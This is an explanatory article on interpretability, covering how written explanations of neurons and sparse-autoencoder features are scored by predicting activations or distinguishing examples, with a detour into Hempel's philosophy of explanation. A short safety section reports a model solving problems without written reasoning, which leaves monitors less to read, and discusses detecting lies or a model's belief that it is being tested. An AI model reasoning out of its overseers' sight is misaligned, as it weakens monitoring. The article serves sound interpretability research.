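# Predicting activations or distinguishing examples: two standards for explaining the parts of a neural network

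## Units, activations and written explanations

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and then predicts what comes next. Anyone with the model's files can print these numbers, but they are much harder to interpret, so researchers write short explanations, in ordinary language, of what one small part of the network responds to, such as mentions of court cases or apostrophes. Language models now write millions of these explanations, far faster than people can check them. Researchers therefore need an automatic way to judge the explanations, but they disagree about what makes one good.

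### Neurons, and why many seem to mean several things

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers called an activation vector, with 512 numbers in one very small model and thousands in a large one. Each layer also contains a block of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes the result through a simple fixed function, and outputs one number, its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own, multiplied by that activation, to the state that later layers use. Most written explanations of a neuron describe which inputs make it active, but not what its activity does to the rest of the computation.

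Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, but many others appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give every concept its own direction and represent many more concepts than it has neurons, but activity along one direction then looks like faint activity along others. This interference does most harm when several concepts occur together, which seldom happens if each concept is rare.

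Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present nearly all the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. With only two dimensions, the five concepts could not each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

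### Features

If a network does spread its concepts across many neurons, a second network might be able to pull them apart again. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took an activation vector x and computed from it a longer list of numbers,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. They rebuilt the vector from the list, as x̂ = Mᵀc, and adjusted M and b to make this quantity small:

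‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of c, multiplied by a constant α that the researchers choose. Every non-zero entry adds to the total, so training drives most entries to zero on any given token. Each entry of c is a feature, and its value is that feature's activation.

One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found is active on some apostrophes, while two others cover those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first feature mainly made a following "s" less likely, as expected. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which separately represent things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Later autoencoders are far bigger. Some of those used by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically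 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* have 131,000 features per layer, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. About 15% of those features were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

Researchers have recently renewed the case for going back to neurons. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the standard examples of superposition. Based on preliminary audits of one open model, it estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

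Cammarata describes the 90% as a rough number that depends on the threshold for "one thing", and that threshold is hard to set. Researchers use different criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and a unit can meet one but fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 position paper, lists five: the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description fits it, it plays one causal role, or nobody can usefully split it further.

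The problem of judging explanations stays much the same whoever turns out to be right about neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number per input. Neurons, features and weighted mixtures of neurons are all units, and the same tests work on all of them.

### Writing an explanation and scoring it

The usual procedure goes back to 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score.

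Paulo and colleagues built their version for very large numbers of features. They first run the model over those 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then give an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed, and prompt it to describe what the excerpts have in common. One feature was active in excerpts about being "forced to retreat" and wanting to "circle back". The explanation was, roughly, prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, they give a scorer model the explanation and a mixture of excerpts, without the activations, and it has to pick out the ones on which the feature is active. One of the excerpts on which this feature was inactive was about frozen pizzas. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200, not including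 scoring.

The scorer predicts an activation for every token in simulation scoring, but only sorts whole texts into activating and non-activating in detection scoring. Some explanations score higher than others, and the reason is usually easy to see. The explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" had a detection score of 0.95, while one that listed nouns for people, places, ideas, concepts and more got 0.68. Guessing would get about 0.5 on an even mixture of activating and non-activating texts.

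The results of this procedure depend on which excerpts the explainer sees and which texts the scorer sees. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only the most strongly activating excerpts, its explanations were concise but failed on weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activations produced explanations that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the scorer see different texts from the explainer, because otherwise an explanation gets credit for fitting incidental details of the 40 excerpts it was based on.

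### Precision and recall

An explanation can be wrong by being too narrow or too broad, and an example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows both errors. It uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active only on the two dogs and the cat. Four people each propose an explanation: "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal".

Recall is the share of a unit's activating cases that the explanation picks out. Precision is the share of the cases the explanation picks out that activate the unit. "Dog" picks out two pictures, and both activate the neuron, so its precision is 2/2. It misses the cat, which also activates the neuron, so its recall is 2/3. "Animal" picks out all six pictures, three of which activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3 and its precision is 3/6.

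| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Only "pet" does well on both recall and precision. Both measures are needed to identify it, because "animal" does just as well on recall and "cat" does just as well on precision. Perhaps the most common way of checking explanations by hand is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the explanation fits. This procedure measures only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

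Overly broad explanations are a bigger problem for real features than the six-picture example suggests, because real features are so rarely active. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active in under 0.01% of texts. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of 10,000, and its explanation matches that text along with 1% of the others. Recall is perfect, but precision is only about 0.01, because just one of the roughly 101 matching texts activates the feature.

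### Two standards, and two meanings of "distinguish"

An explanation can be judged by how well it predicts activations (the predictive standard) or by how well it separates the right cases from the wrong ones (the discriminative standard).

The two standards often agree, but they can differ. Suppose the pets neuron has an activation of 9 on dogs and 2 on cats. "Pet" still separates the six pictures perfectly, but "pets, dogs above all" would predict the numbers better because it includes the difference in strength. Real explanations sometimes include this kind of detail. In one written for Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 named the number 5 and added that personal names and some nouns produce moderate to low activation.

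The discriminative standard is more demanding when the wrong cases are near misses, meaning that they closely resemble the right ones. For the pets neuron, a photograph of a wolf would be a much better test than a photograph of a bridge. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model given the paper's neuron descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The wrong cases in that test were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

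The word "distinguish" has two senses here. So far it has meant telling inputs apart, by using a fixed explanation to judge which texts or pictures activate a unit. But some explanations describe a whole activation vector at one moment, such as those from the natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). For these, distinguishing means telling a true description of a given vector from a false one that sounds just as plausible, for example whether the vector encodes a belief that the conversation is a test or a belief that it is real.

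Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other, and the first is easier to check. Researchers can find out whether a text activates a unit by running the model and measuring the unit's activation. They can't directly measure whether a vector encodes a belief about being tested, so they need independent evidence.

### Why the choice matters for safety

One reason to look inside a model is the growing concern that its words may not reveal what it is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read.

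Suppose an auditor finds a feature with the explanation "the speaker is lying" and uses it as an alarm. If the explanation has low precision, the feature is inactive during many lies, and the auditor will miss them. If it has low recall, the feature is often active when nobody is lying, and the auditor will get false alarms. This reverses how the two terms apply to an ordinary lie detector, because here the explanation is tested against the activations, which are treated as the truth. The auditor may care little about whether the explanation predicts an activation of 4 or of 7, unless the alarm's threshold is between them.

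For someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, a unit's effect on the output matters at least as much as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using their most strongly activating passages, automated descriptions and readings of what the neurons add to the output. They found that steering a model with those neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. An explanation of what activates a unit can, however, leave out its effect. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

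OpenAI raised the same difficulty in 2023 with a simpler case. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. In either case, the explanation "full stops" would predict the neuron's activations and separate the inputs that activate it from those that don't equally well, but nobody could use it to predict the effect of switching the neuron off. Some researchers therefore use a third, causal standard, under which an explanation is good only if it predicts what changes when someone alters the unit.

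## The case for predicting activations

The idea that a good explanation should let people predict things is much older than neural networks. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, began with a thermometer. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then quickly rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the particular case, such as the glass tube and the hot water, with general laws about heat and expansion, and the drop and rise follow logically from these facts and laws together.

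Anyone who knew those facts and laws beforehand could have predicted both movements. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical structure and differ only in whether the event or the argument comes first. They considered an explanation fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed falls short, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blow-out alone. They thought explanations were important because their predictive power lets people anticipate new events and, to some extent, control them.

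A unit in a neural network fits this scheme well. An explanation like "mentions of court cases" serves as the general law, a new text provides the particular facts, and the unit's activation is the event. Someone with the explanation and the text should be able to work out the activation without running the network. Short explanations are rarely exact enough for strict deduction, but Hempel later accepted statistical explanations too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he considered these good to the extent that they make the outcome highly probable. Under the predictive standard, explanations of units are graded in much the same way.

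### OpenAI's method, step by step

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of GPT-2's neurons by using them to predict the neurons' activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read the explanation and a batch of test texts without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token.

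The simulator works on a scale from 0 to 10. At each token, it gives a probability to each of the eleven whole numbers, and the simulated activation is their average, weighted by those probabilities:

s = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 10·p₁₀

If the simulator gives a 70% chance to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the simulated activation is 2.

The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations and the simulated ones:

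r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over the test tokens. Each product in the numerator is positive when both activations are above average or both are below. The score is therefore close to 1 when the real and simulated activations rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

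The pets neuron from the six-picture example shows which explanations score well on this measure. Suppose again that its activation is 9 on dogs, 2 on cats and 0 on everything else, and that a simulator predicts these (invented) activations from three explanations.

| | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
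| "pets, dogs above all" | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| "dog" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "pet" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

"Dog" scores much higher than "pet", even though only "pet" separates the six pictures perfectly. The cat's activation is so weak that leaving the cat out lowers the score only a little, while predicting an 8 for it lowers the score a lot. "Animal" would lead the simulator to predict the same number for all six pictures, which would make the correlation undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

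GPT-4's explanations mostly failed by this measure, and OpenAI found that even most high-scoring neurons were not very interesting. The technique also worked worse on larger models. A defender of the predictive standard can count these results in its favour, because a more lenient measure might have hidden the failure. Atkinson and Feucht similarly argue that the poor scores let everyone see how much work remains.

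### Later uses of the score

Researchers have kept the measure and made it faster to compute. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce explained all 458,752 neurons of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompting a large model to simulate every neuron was too slow, so they trained a small one to predict activations directly. For each neuron, an explainer model wrote 25 candidate explanations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest simulation score. These explanations averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for explanations written by people. This comparison probably favors the automated explanations slightly, because the researchers used the same kind of score to choose each one from 25.

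In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the score to judge models that describe their own features. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model in place of a word and trained the model to describe what activates that feature. On features not seen in training, the model's descriptions had an average simulation score of about 0.45. The existing descriptions of those features, which came from the same collection as the training examples, averaged 0.43.

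The difference is small, but grading the new descriptions by their similarity to the existing ones could not have revealed it, because the existing ones would get full marks by definition. Prediction doesn't need a reference answer, since the activations come from the network. Li and colleagues could therefore also score descriptions of whole activation vectors, for which no reference descriptions existed. They treated each vector as a direction and measured how closely the model's states on other texts matched that direction. The trained models scored about 0.50 on this test, compared with 0.39 for reusing the description of the most similar known feature.

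### Strength, vagueness and a single number

One argument for predicting activations is that their size affects the rest of the network. A neuron with an activation of 9 affects later layers much more strongly than it does with an activation of 2, so an explanation that leaves out this difference leaves out part of the neuron's behaviour. Including the difference improves an explanation's simulation score, but not its score on a test that only sorts texts into activating and non-activating.

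This argument's weak point is its assumption that activation strength means something people can put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested this with groups of five texts that all activated the same feature. They ranked the feature's activations by strength and divided them into tenths, then took four texts from one tenth and the fifth from another. A language model had to find the odd one out, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. It succeeded 51% of the time when the four were among the strongest and the odd one was among the weakest, but only about 13% of the time when the four were among the weakest and the odd one was among the strongest. If these features simply measured how much of something a text contains, the two results should have been about the same. Paulo and Belrose saw no clear evidence of features like that.

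So activation strength carries some information about the text, but a stronger activation doesn't simply mean more of the same thing. This weakens the case for predicting activations less than it might seem to. If part of a unit's strength is noise, no explanation can predict that part, and the noise lowers every explanation's score by about the same factor. The best explanation still scores highest, although its score can't reach 1.

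Another argument is that vague explanations score badly. A simulator can only score well if it predicts high activations on the right tokens and low ones on the rest, and a vague explanation gives it no way to tell them apart. Choi and colleagues show five candidate explanations for one neuron. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, though it would probably have satisfied someone skimming the neuron's top texts, which included a notice to shareholders and a software bug report. A candidate about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about capital letters, "especially 'A', 'B'", scored 0.28. The best candidate, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

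How well this works depends on the test texts. Choi and colleagues used the 20 most strongly activating texts, plus five random ones to penalise broad explanations. That may not be enough. The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring still favours recall, so it can score overly broad explanations too highly.

Because each explanation gets a single score, a program can also generate many candidate explanations of the same unit and keep the best one, without anyone having to judge them. Choi and colleagues found that the best score improved with the number of candidates along an almost perfect power law, so they could predict how much extra computing would improve the score. OpenAI got higher scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and then revise its explanations based on the neuron's activations on them.

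Bills and colleagues also adjusted the unit itself. They started from a random direction in the model's tenth layer, had GPT-4 explain it, shifted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, while ordinary neurons in that layer scored 0.15. Both scores use top-and-random sampling, a mix of the most strongly activating texts and randomly drawn ones.

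When people optimise explanations this hard, the explanations might become a private code between two copies of GPT-4 that predicts activations well but makes no sense to people. Bills and colleagues tested for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Simulation is also expensive because, as Paulo and Belrose note, it takes a fairly large model to get meaningful results.

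### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

If an explanation really captures when and how strongly a unit is active, a simulator that has only the explanation should be able to stand in for the unit while the network is running. Bills and colleagues built a test on this idea, known as ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, slightly simplified:

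score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) stands for the model's next-token probabilities on text x. In m(x, n = s(x)), neuron n takes its simulated activations, and in m(x, n = μ) it stays fixed at its average activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the tokens of the text, and E is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they disturb it as much as the average activation does, and negative if they disturb it more. If they disturb it a quarter as much, the score is 0.75.

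This test weights each prediction error by its effect on the rest of the model, so an error that doesn't change what the later layers compute isn't penalized. The test also takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Two years later, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the substitution on a whole layer at once. They trained a transcoder on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. This one had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then read each feature's explanation and a text, and predicted the feature's activation on the last token. This took about 327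 million predictions for 10,000 texts.

The raw predictions were far too high in far too many cases, so Paulo and Belrose corrected them by rank. For example, they replaced a prediction in the top 1% for a feature with a value typical of the top 1% of that feature's real activations. Since most features are inactive almost all the time, this turned most of the predictions into zeros. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the correlation with the real activations unchanged, but when a network has to run on the predictions, they must also be the right size.

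Even after this correction, the rewritten model was about as bad at predicting the next token as a model with the layer's output set to zero. It performed like an early version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of the training data. Part of the loss came from the transcoder itself, since inserting it without replacing any activations already reduced the model's performance to that of a version trained on about 25% of the data. Without the correction, the rewritten model performed like one that had barely been trained. Paulo and Belrose did better than the zeroed layer when they matched the predictions to the empirical distribution of activations. They expected a larger and more expensive calibration sample to approximate that distribution.

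Paulo and Belrose blamed the explanations for not being specific enough. When a feature was inactive, the simulator recognised this only about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, that means roughly 6,500 false alarms on every token, against 32 features that are really active. Even 99% accuracy would leave more than 300. They concluded that an explanation has to identify where a feature is *not* active, and suggested writing explanations from contrasts between very similar features.

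Someone who favours prediction would see this as a failure of current explanations, which the substitution test exposed. But an explanation could pass the test without helping us understand what a neuron is for. For example, a simulator using the explanation "full stops" could perfectly replace OpenAI's full-stop neuron and leave the model's output unchanged.

### The flagpole, the barometer and paresis

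Philosophers raised a similar worry about Hempel and Oppenheim's view, which came to stand for two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate scientific prediction could serve as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* reports that philosophers generally accepted the first claim but not the second.

The best-known counterexample is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole, one of several that Salmon discusses in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the pole's shadow has length s = h / tan θ. The pole's height and the sun's position explain the shadow's length. The same law gives h = s × tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow can work out the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading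 likewise predicts a storm without explaining it, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

The flagpole example is not much of a problem for explanations of units, because the text causes the activation and a simulator predicts the activation from the text, just as one might predict the shadow from the pole. The barometer example is a bigger problem. Suppose a neuron is active on the "v." between any two names. In ordinary text, nearly every such "v." is in the name of a court case, so "the 'v.' in names of court cases" would predict the activations very well. But the neuron has nothing to do with the law, and it would be just as active on the "v." on a poster for a boxing match.

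A defender of prediction can reply that the explanation would make wrong predictions if someone tested it on boxing posters, so the fault lies in the choice of texts and not in prediction as a standard. This reply works whenever somebody thinks of the rival explanation and can find or write texts on which the two explanations predict different activations.

Hempel later conceded that grounds for believing something happened need not explain why it happened, though he still held that a good explanation provides such grounds. Others have tried to repair his account by allowing an explanation to cite only conditions that are responsible for the event under the relevant laws. This rule allows the flagpole's height to explain the length of its shadow but not the reverse, so it also implies that some predictions explain nothing. On either approach, predictive power is necessary for a good explanation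 but not sufficient.

Michael Scriven disputed even that requirement. Paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Scriven argued that untreated syphilis explains why a particular patient has paresis, although no doctor could have predicted it. Hempel replied that the explanation is incomplete because so few untreated patients develop the disease. Scriven's explanation has the same gap as the story about the tyre.

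Hempel's reply is stronger for neural networks than for medicine, where someone could defend Scriven's view of paresis by supposing that chance decides who falls ill. Suppose a feature is active only in legal texts, but only in a few of them. Like untreated syphilis as an explanation of paresis, "legal text" then has perfect recall but poor precision. A network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so something in the text must separate the legal texts that activate the feature from those that don't. That difference may not fit into a short sentence. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may behave in ways nobody can describe briefly, and in those cases a low score is due to the neuron as much as the explanation.

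High scores are harder to interpret. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an audit of OpenAI's explanations, found high error rates and little or no causal effect, even among those with the highest confidence. When OpenAI published the explanations, it had warned that its method did not try to explain the mechanism that makes a neuron active, so even a high-scoring explanation might be "simply describing a correlation" and could fail badly on texts unlike those in the test.

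## The case for distinguishing examples

If a feature is active on only one text in 10,000, someone who can identify that text knows most of what there is to know about the feature. Paulo and colleagues based their tests on this fact. They think an explanation should serve as a binary classifier, meaning that someone who has read it can sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The strength of the activation matters much less.

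Their argument is about variance, the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of texts, and that its activation on those texts averages μ, with a standard deviation of σ. A crude predictor knows when the feature is active but not how strongly. Its best guess is μ on the activating texts and 0 everywhere else, and the share of the variance it accounts for is

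(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a rare feature, 1 − p is almost 1. If σ is half of μ, the crude predictor accounts for 80% of the variance, but if σ equals μ, it accounts for only half. Paulo and colleagues say that a predictor like this could capture most of the variance because features are so rarely active, but the non-zero activations must also be fairly similar in size.

The pets neuron shows how much rarity helps. On the six pictures, "pet" had a simulation score of 0.82. If the neuron had the same activations but was active on only three pictures in 30,000, "pet" would score 0.90, still below the 0.99 for "dog".

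EleutherAI, which did much of this work, uses an example to illustrate the two ways a classifier can fail. Its example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers the "stop" in "bus stop". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

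### Four ways to score a classifier

In detection, the scorer answers yes or no for each text as a whole. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 activating texts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore averaged the accuracy on the two groups, which gives such a scorer 50%.

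Under this sampling, the weakest activations count as much as the strongest, so an explanation that fits only the strongest texts scores badly. It also helps to look at the results for activating and non-activating texts separately. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to write texts that strongly activate a given feature. When given explanations based on these invented texts, the scorer accepted only 38% of the real activating texts, compared with 71% for explanations based on excerpts from real documents. It also rejected more of the non-activating texts. The explanations based on invented texts were therefore specific but too narrow, which a single average could have hidden.

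In detection, the scorer doesn't have to say which word activates the feature. Fuzzing tests this by showing the scorer activating texts with some tokens marked and asking whether the marks are in the right places. For each tenth of the activation range, EleutherAI marked five texts correctly and two incorrectly, choosing the wrong tokens at random. An explanation that gets the topic right but the word wrong should therefore do worse on fuzzing than on detection. Paulo and colleagues show one feature whose explanation, which described first-, second- and third-person pronouns, scored 0.90 on detection and 0.70 on fuzzing. An explanation that names the right words but leaves out the context they need can do better on fuzzing than on detection, especially when the words are common.

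For surprisal scoring, the scorer doesn't answer questions at all. It is a base model, one that simply predicts text, and the test measures whether reading the explanation z makes a text x less surprising than reading a fixed stand-in explanation z̃ does:

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

The explanation "mentions of court cases" should make a sentence about an appeal more probable and barely change the probability of a recipe. If it makes the sentence eight times as probable, the sentence's information value is log 8, or about 2.1. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text has a higher information value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. In principle, the score favours explanations that get both the subject and the particular words right. It also depends on how well the scorer adjusts its predictions to the explanation, and Paulo and colleagues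 thought their set-up could be improved.

Embedding scoring uses the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the explanation is good, its list should be closer to those of the activating texts than to those of the rest. The score is again the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and one with 7 billion didn't do significantly better. The method probably suits explanations of subject matter better than explanations of form, since a text that contains an apostrophe usually isn't about apostrophes.

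Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs for testing each explanation on 100 texts. The scorer is Llama 70B in every row except the embedding row. They give no figure for surprisal.

| Test | What the scorer does | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | compares meanings | 4,000 | $50 |
| Detection | answers yes or no for each text | 17,000 | $588 |
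| Fuzzing | answers yes or no for each set of marks | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | predicts every activation | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | predicts every activation | 496,900 | $18,700 |

Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. That form also requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models didn't provide. Paulo and colleagues argue that the real cost gap is wider, because a stronger scorer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced higher simulation scores than Llama but similar detection scores. They compare detection by Llama with simulation by Claude, and the latter costs $31,500.

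Researchers with a fixed budget can run a cheap test on many more texts, including weakly activating ones, though a cheap test isn't necessarily a good one. Simulation scoring has usually relied on a small sample weighted towards the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to screen out bad explanations quickly, and detection and fuzzing together to judge the rest.

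### Choosing between examples

Surprisal and embedding scores both depend on comparing pairs of texts, one that activates the feature and one that doesn't. Researchers had people make choices like this long before they had language models do it. Paulo and Belrose trace one version to 2009, when Chang and colleagues showed people a set of words that a statistical model had grouped into a topic, plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the added word. In research on image models, Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used a two-way forced choice, in which people saw two images and had to say which one strongly activated a particular unit.

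A forced choice between two examples penalises explanations that are too broad or too narrow, because people have to guess when an explanation fits both or neither. How much the result means depends on how similar the examples are.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used pairs that were hard to tell apart. They had trained a model to explain features. For each feature, the model proposed six explanations, and another model wrote four short texts to fit each one. He and colleagues ran these texts through the network and trained the explainer to prefer explanations whose texts activated the feature strongly. An existing explanation of one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. The new explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its software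 libraries, and the text written to fit it produced an activation of about 136, above the previous recorded maximum of 81.

He and colleagues had three annotators check the explanations. The annotators saw each explanation with two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that had a similar meaning but zero activation. The researchers hid which method had produced each explanation and randomised the order of the texts. Each annotator judged 50 features, so guessing would get about 25 right.

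| Source of the explanation | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, a public library of explanations | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.7 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

The Neuronpedia explanations did only a little better than guessing. Many descriptions that look reasonable on their own evidently lack the detail needed to tell an activating text from a similar one. The three-point lead over Claude is less convincing because there were only three annotators. The activating text also always activated the feature strongly, so an explanation wasn't penalized for covering only the strongest activations. He and colleagues found signs that their training encourages this narrowness, because explanations chosen for the highest activation can miss some of the feature's broader meaning.

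Picking the right text from two is also much easier than knowing what will activate a feature. In another test, a language model wrote ten sentences for each of SAEExplainer's explanations. Between 27% and 58% of these sentences, depending on the model and layer, reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. EleutherAI found in a similar 2024 test that many explanations produced no activating sentences. This kind of test can miss that an explanation is too broad. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" but the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop".

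He and colleagues also checked whether different features get different explanations. Among all pairs of 2,000 features, they took the 10% whose directions were least alike and counted how many had explanations that ranked among the 10% most similar. If the explanations were unrelated to the features, the share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia, 6.7% for Claude and 3.7% for SAEExplainer. Neuronpedia's result may look worse than it is, because the least similar directions can be opposites, and opposites often concern the same subject. But some of its explanations were plainly too generic. It described one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and a very different one as technical terms related to databases and software development.

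People can also tell examples apart without reading any explanation. Paulo and Belrose's basic intruder test uses five short texts, four that activate a feature and an intruder that activates only other features. The activating tokens are marked, and so are some random tokens in the intruder, so that the marks don't give it away. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the four activating texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well and badly on largely the same features, with a correlation of 0.83.

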